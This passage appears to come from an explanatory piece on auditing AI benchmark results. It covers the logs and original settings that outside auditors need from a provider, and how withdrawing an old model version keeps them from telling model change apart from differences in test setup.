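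Outsiders can do part of this if the benchmark is public and the model is available through an API, but they need the provider to supply the log and the original settings. The date is the hardest part to recover. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the auditor cannot tell how much of the change since January came from the model and how much came from differences between the original laboratory test and the auditor's repeat of it.
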